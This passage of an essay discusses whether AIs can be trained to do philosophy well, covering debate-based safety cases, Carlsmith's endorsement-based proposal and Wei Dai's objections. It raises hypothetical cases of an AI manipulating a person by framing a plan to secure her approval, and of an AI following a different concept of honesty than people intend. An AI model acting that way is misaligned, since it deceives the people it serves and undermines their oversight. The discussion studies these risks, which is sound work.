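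*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, suggests that one highly capable AI could point out the flaws in another's work. The proposal assumes that the human judgements used in training reward correct answers reliably enough. It also needs a way to stop debaters from winning with a false argument whose flaw neither side could find in any practical amount of time. The first assumption is especially hard to test in philosophy. If half of the judges favour Moore and half favour the sceptic, about half are rewarding the wrong answer, and nobody can tell which half.

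### Philosophy that people would endorse

In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues instead that people need AIs that do philosophy in ways humans would endorse on reflection. This replaces the question of whether an answer is true with whether people would accept the reasoning behind it after thinking carefully.

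Carlsmith notes that philosophers often extend familiar concepts to unfamiliar cases, as when they ask whether Gettier's characters have knowledge. AIs will have to do this all the time because they will face new kinds of decisions. There may be no objectively correct way to do it. For example, it is unclear whether there is a single right way to apply existing moral practices to medical experiments on pigs. People may still want an AI to reason about the pigs as they would themselves, just because that way of reasoning is theirs.

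To build such AIs, Carlsmith would collect examples of excellent philosophical reasoning, especially by people who had to apply a principle to a new case in real life. Expert philosophers would evaluate the AIs' reasoning, and methods like debate might help them evaluate reasoning they couldn't judge unaided. Researchers would also let AIs reflect on their own principles in a secure setting, to see what conclusions they reached. He expects advanced AIs to become capable of this kind of philosophy eventually, but thinks it will be harder to make sure they do it. For example, an AI might know exactly how thoughtful people would extend the concept of honesty but follow a different concept.

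Trust in the AI's reasoning would be justified if people endorsed it after full reflection. Nobody has completed such reflection, so developers would have to rely on what people approve of now and on predictions of what they would approve of later. People may also reach different conclusions, as two careful users of Rawls's method can. Carlsmith accepts this. He compares the question of whose philosophy an AI should follow with the question of whose values it should have, and doesn't try to settle either.

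One of Carlsmith's own examples shows where the test of endorsement is weakest. Suppose that an AI wants to avoid manipulating someone but isn't sure whether a certain way of talking to her would count as manipulation. It could ask her, but it can predict that she will approve if it describes the plan one way and object if it describes it another way. Because the AI can determine her answer by how it describes the plan, her endorsement is poor evidence that it has not manipulated her. He concludes that AIs need a good concept of manipulation before people rely on them much, and that people may not be able to supply that concept case by case.

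Endorsement is also a better aim for some questions than for others. If moral truth is whatever people would accept on reflection, an AI that passed the test would be right about morality. But whether God exists does not depend on what anybody would accept, so people could reflect carefully and still get it wrong.

In a January 2026 comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Wei Dai argued that philosophers disagree so much that a large part of human philosophy, including its methods, must be wrong. He thinks developers who want AIs to do human-like philosophy must therefore impose their own tradition on everyone else, have the AIs reproduce the whole range of traditions, or find some compromise, and he finds none of these options acceptable. He also doubts that human evaluations would stay reliable once AIs far more capable than people were optimising for them.

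This objection is strong if the goal is to find out which philosophical views are true, but Carlsmith's main goal is more modest. He notes that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time and life goes on, and that seeing why an AI should not kill everyone doesn't require subtle philosophy. An AI that shared humanity's philosophical mistakes might still be safe to live with, though it would be less useful for settling the dispute between Moore and the sceptic.

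### Is science a good guide to philosophy?

Shulman's plan assumes that methods that work in science will also work in philosophy. Wei Dai wrote in 2023 that people seem to understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two do not make progress in obviously similar ways. He therefore found it "suspicious" that the same AI methods should work equally well for both. He has also worried that AIs might overtake people in most areas but lag behind in philosophy, and that by then it might be too late to pause.

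*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026) presents the opposite case. If Williamson is right that philosophy is a science like the others, then an AI that can use the methods of the sciences should be able to use those of philosophy too. And if philosophy advances through small contributions by thousands of researchers rather than rare leaps of genius, many copies of an AI could work on its problems at once. The post nonetheless concludes that Wei Dai is more likely to be right.

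A comment on the post asks why nobody has formalised philosophy if it is just another science. Mathematics has logic and set theory, and science has Solomonoff induction, a mathematical rule that predicts a sequence of observations by considering every computer program that could have produced it and giving more weight to shorter ones. The commenter says both are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing remotely like them. Another commenter suggests this is because physicists and mathematicians can agree on their definitions and move on, whereas philosophers also study how people form categories, and have to use categories to do it.

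The lack of a formal theory is probably not the main obstacle. Scientists made discoveries for centuries before Solomonoff induction existed, and they still rarely use it. Image models learned to draw hands without a theory of hands, because people could tell good hands from bad ones and developers could use those judgments to improve the models. By the same reasoning, an AI could become good at philosophy without anyone understanding how philosophy works, if someone could reliably recognise good philosophy.

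That makes Wei Dai's point about hands more important than his point about understanding. It also gives Williamson's side a partial answer, because people can recognise some kinds of good philosophical work quite reliably. An AI could learn from raters' feedback to find mistakes like the one in the Aunt Dahlia argument, and many copies of it could look for them at once. But where raters still disagree after discussion, as they did about whether one imagined case was intuitively compelling, the AI has no agreed rating to train on.
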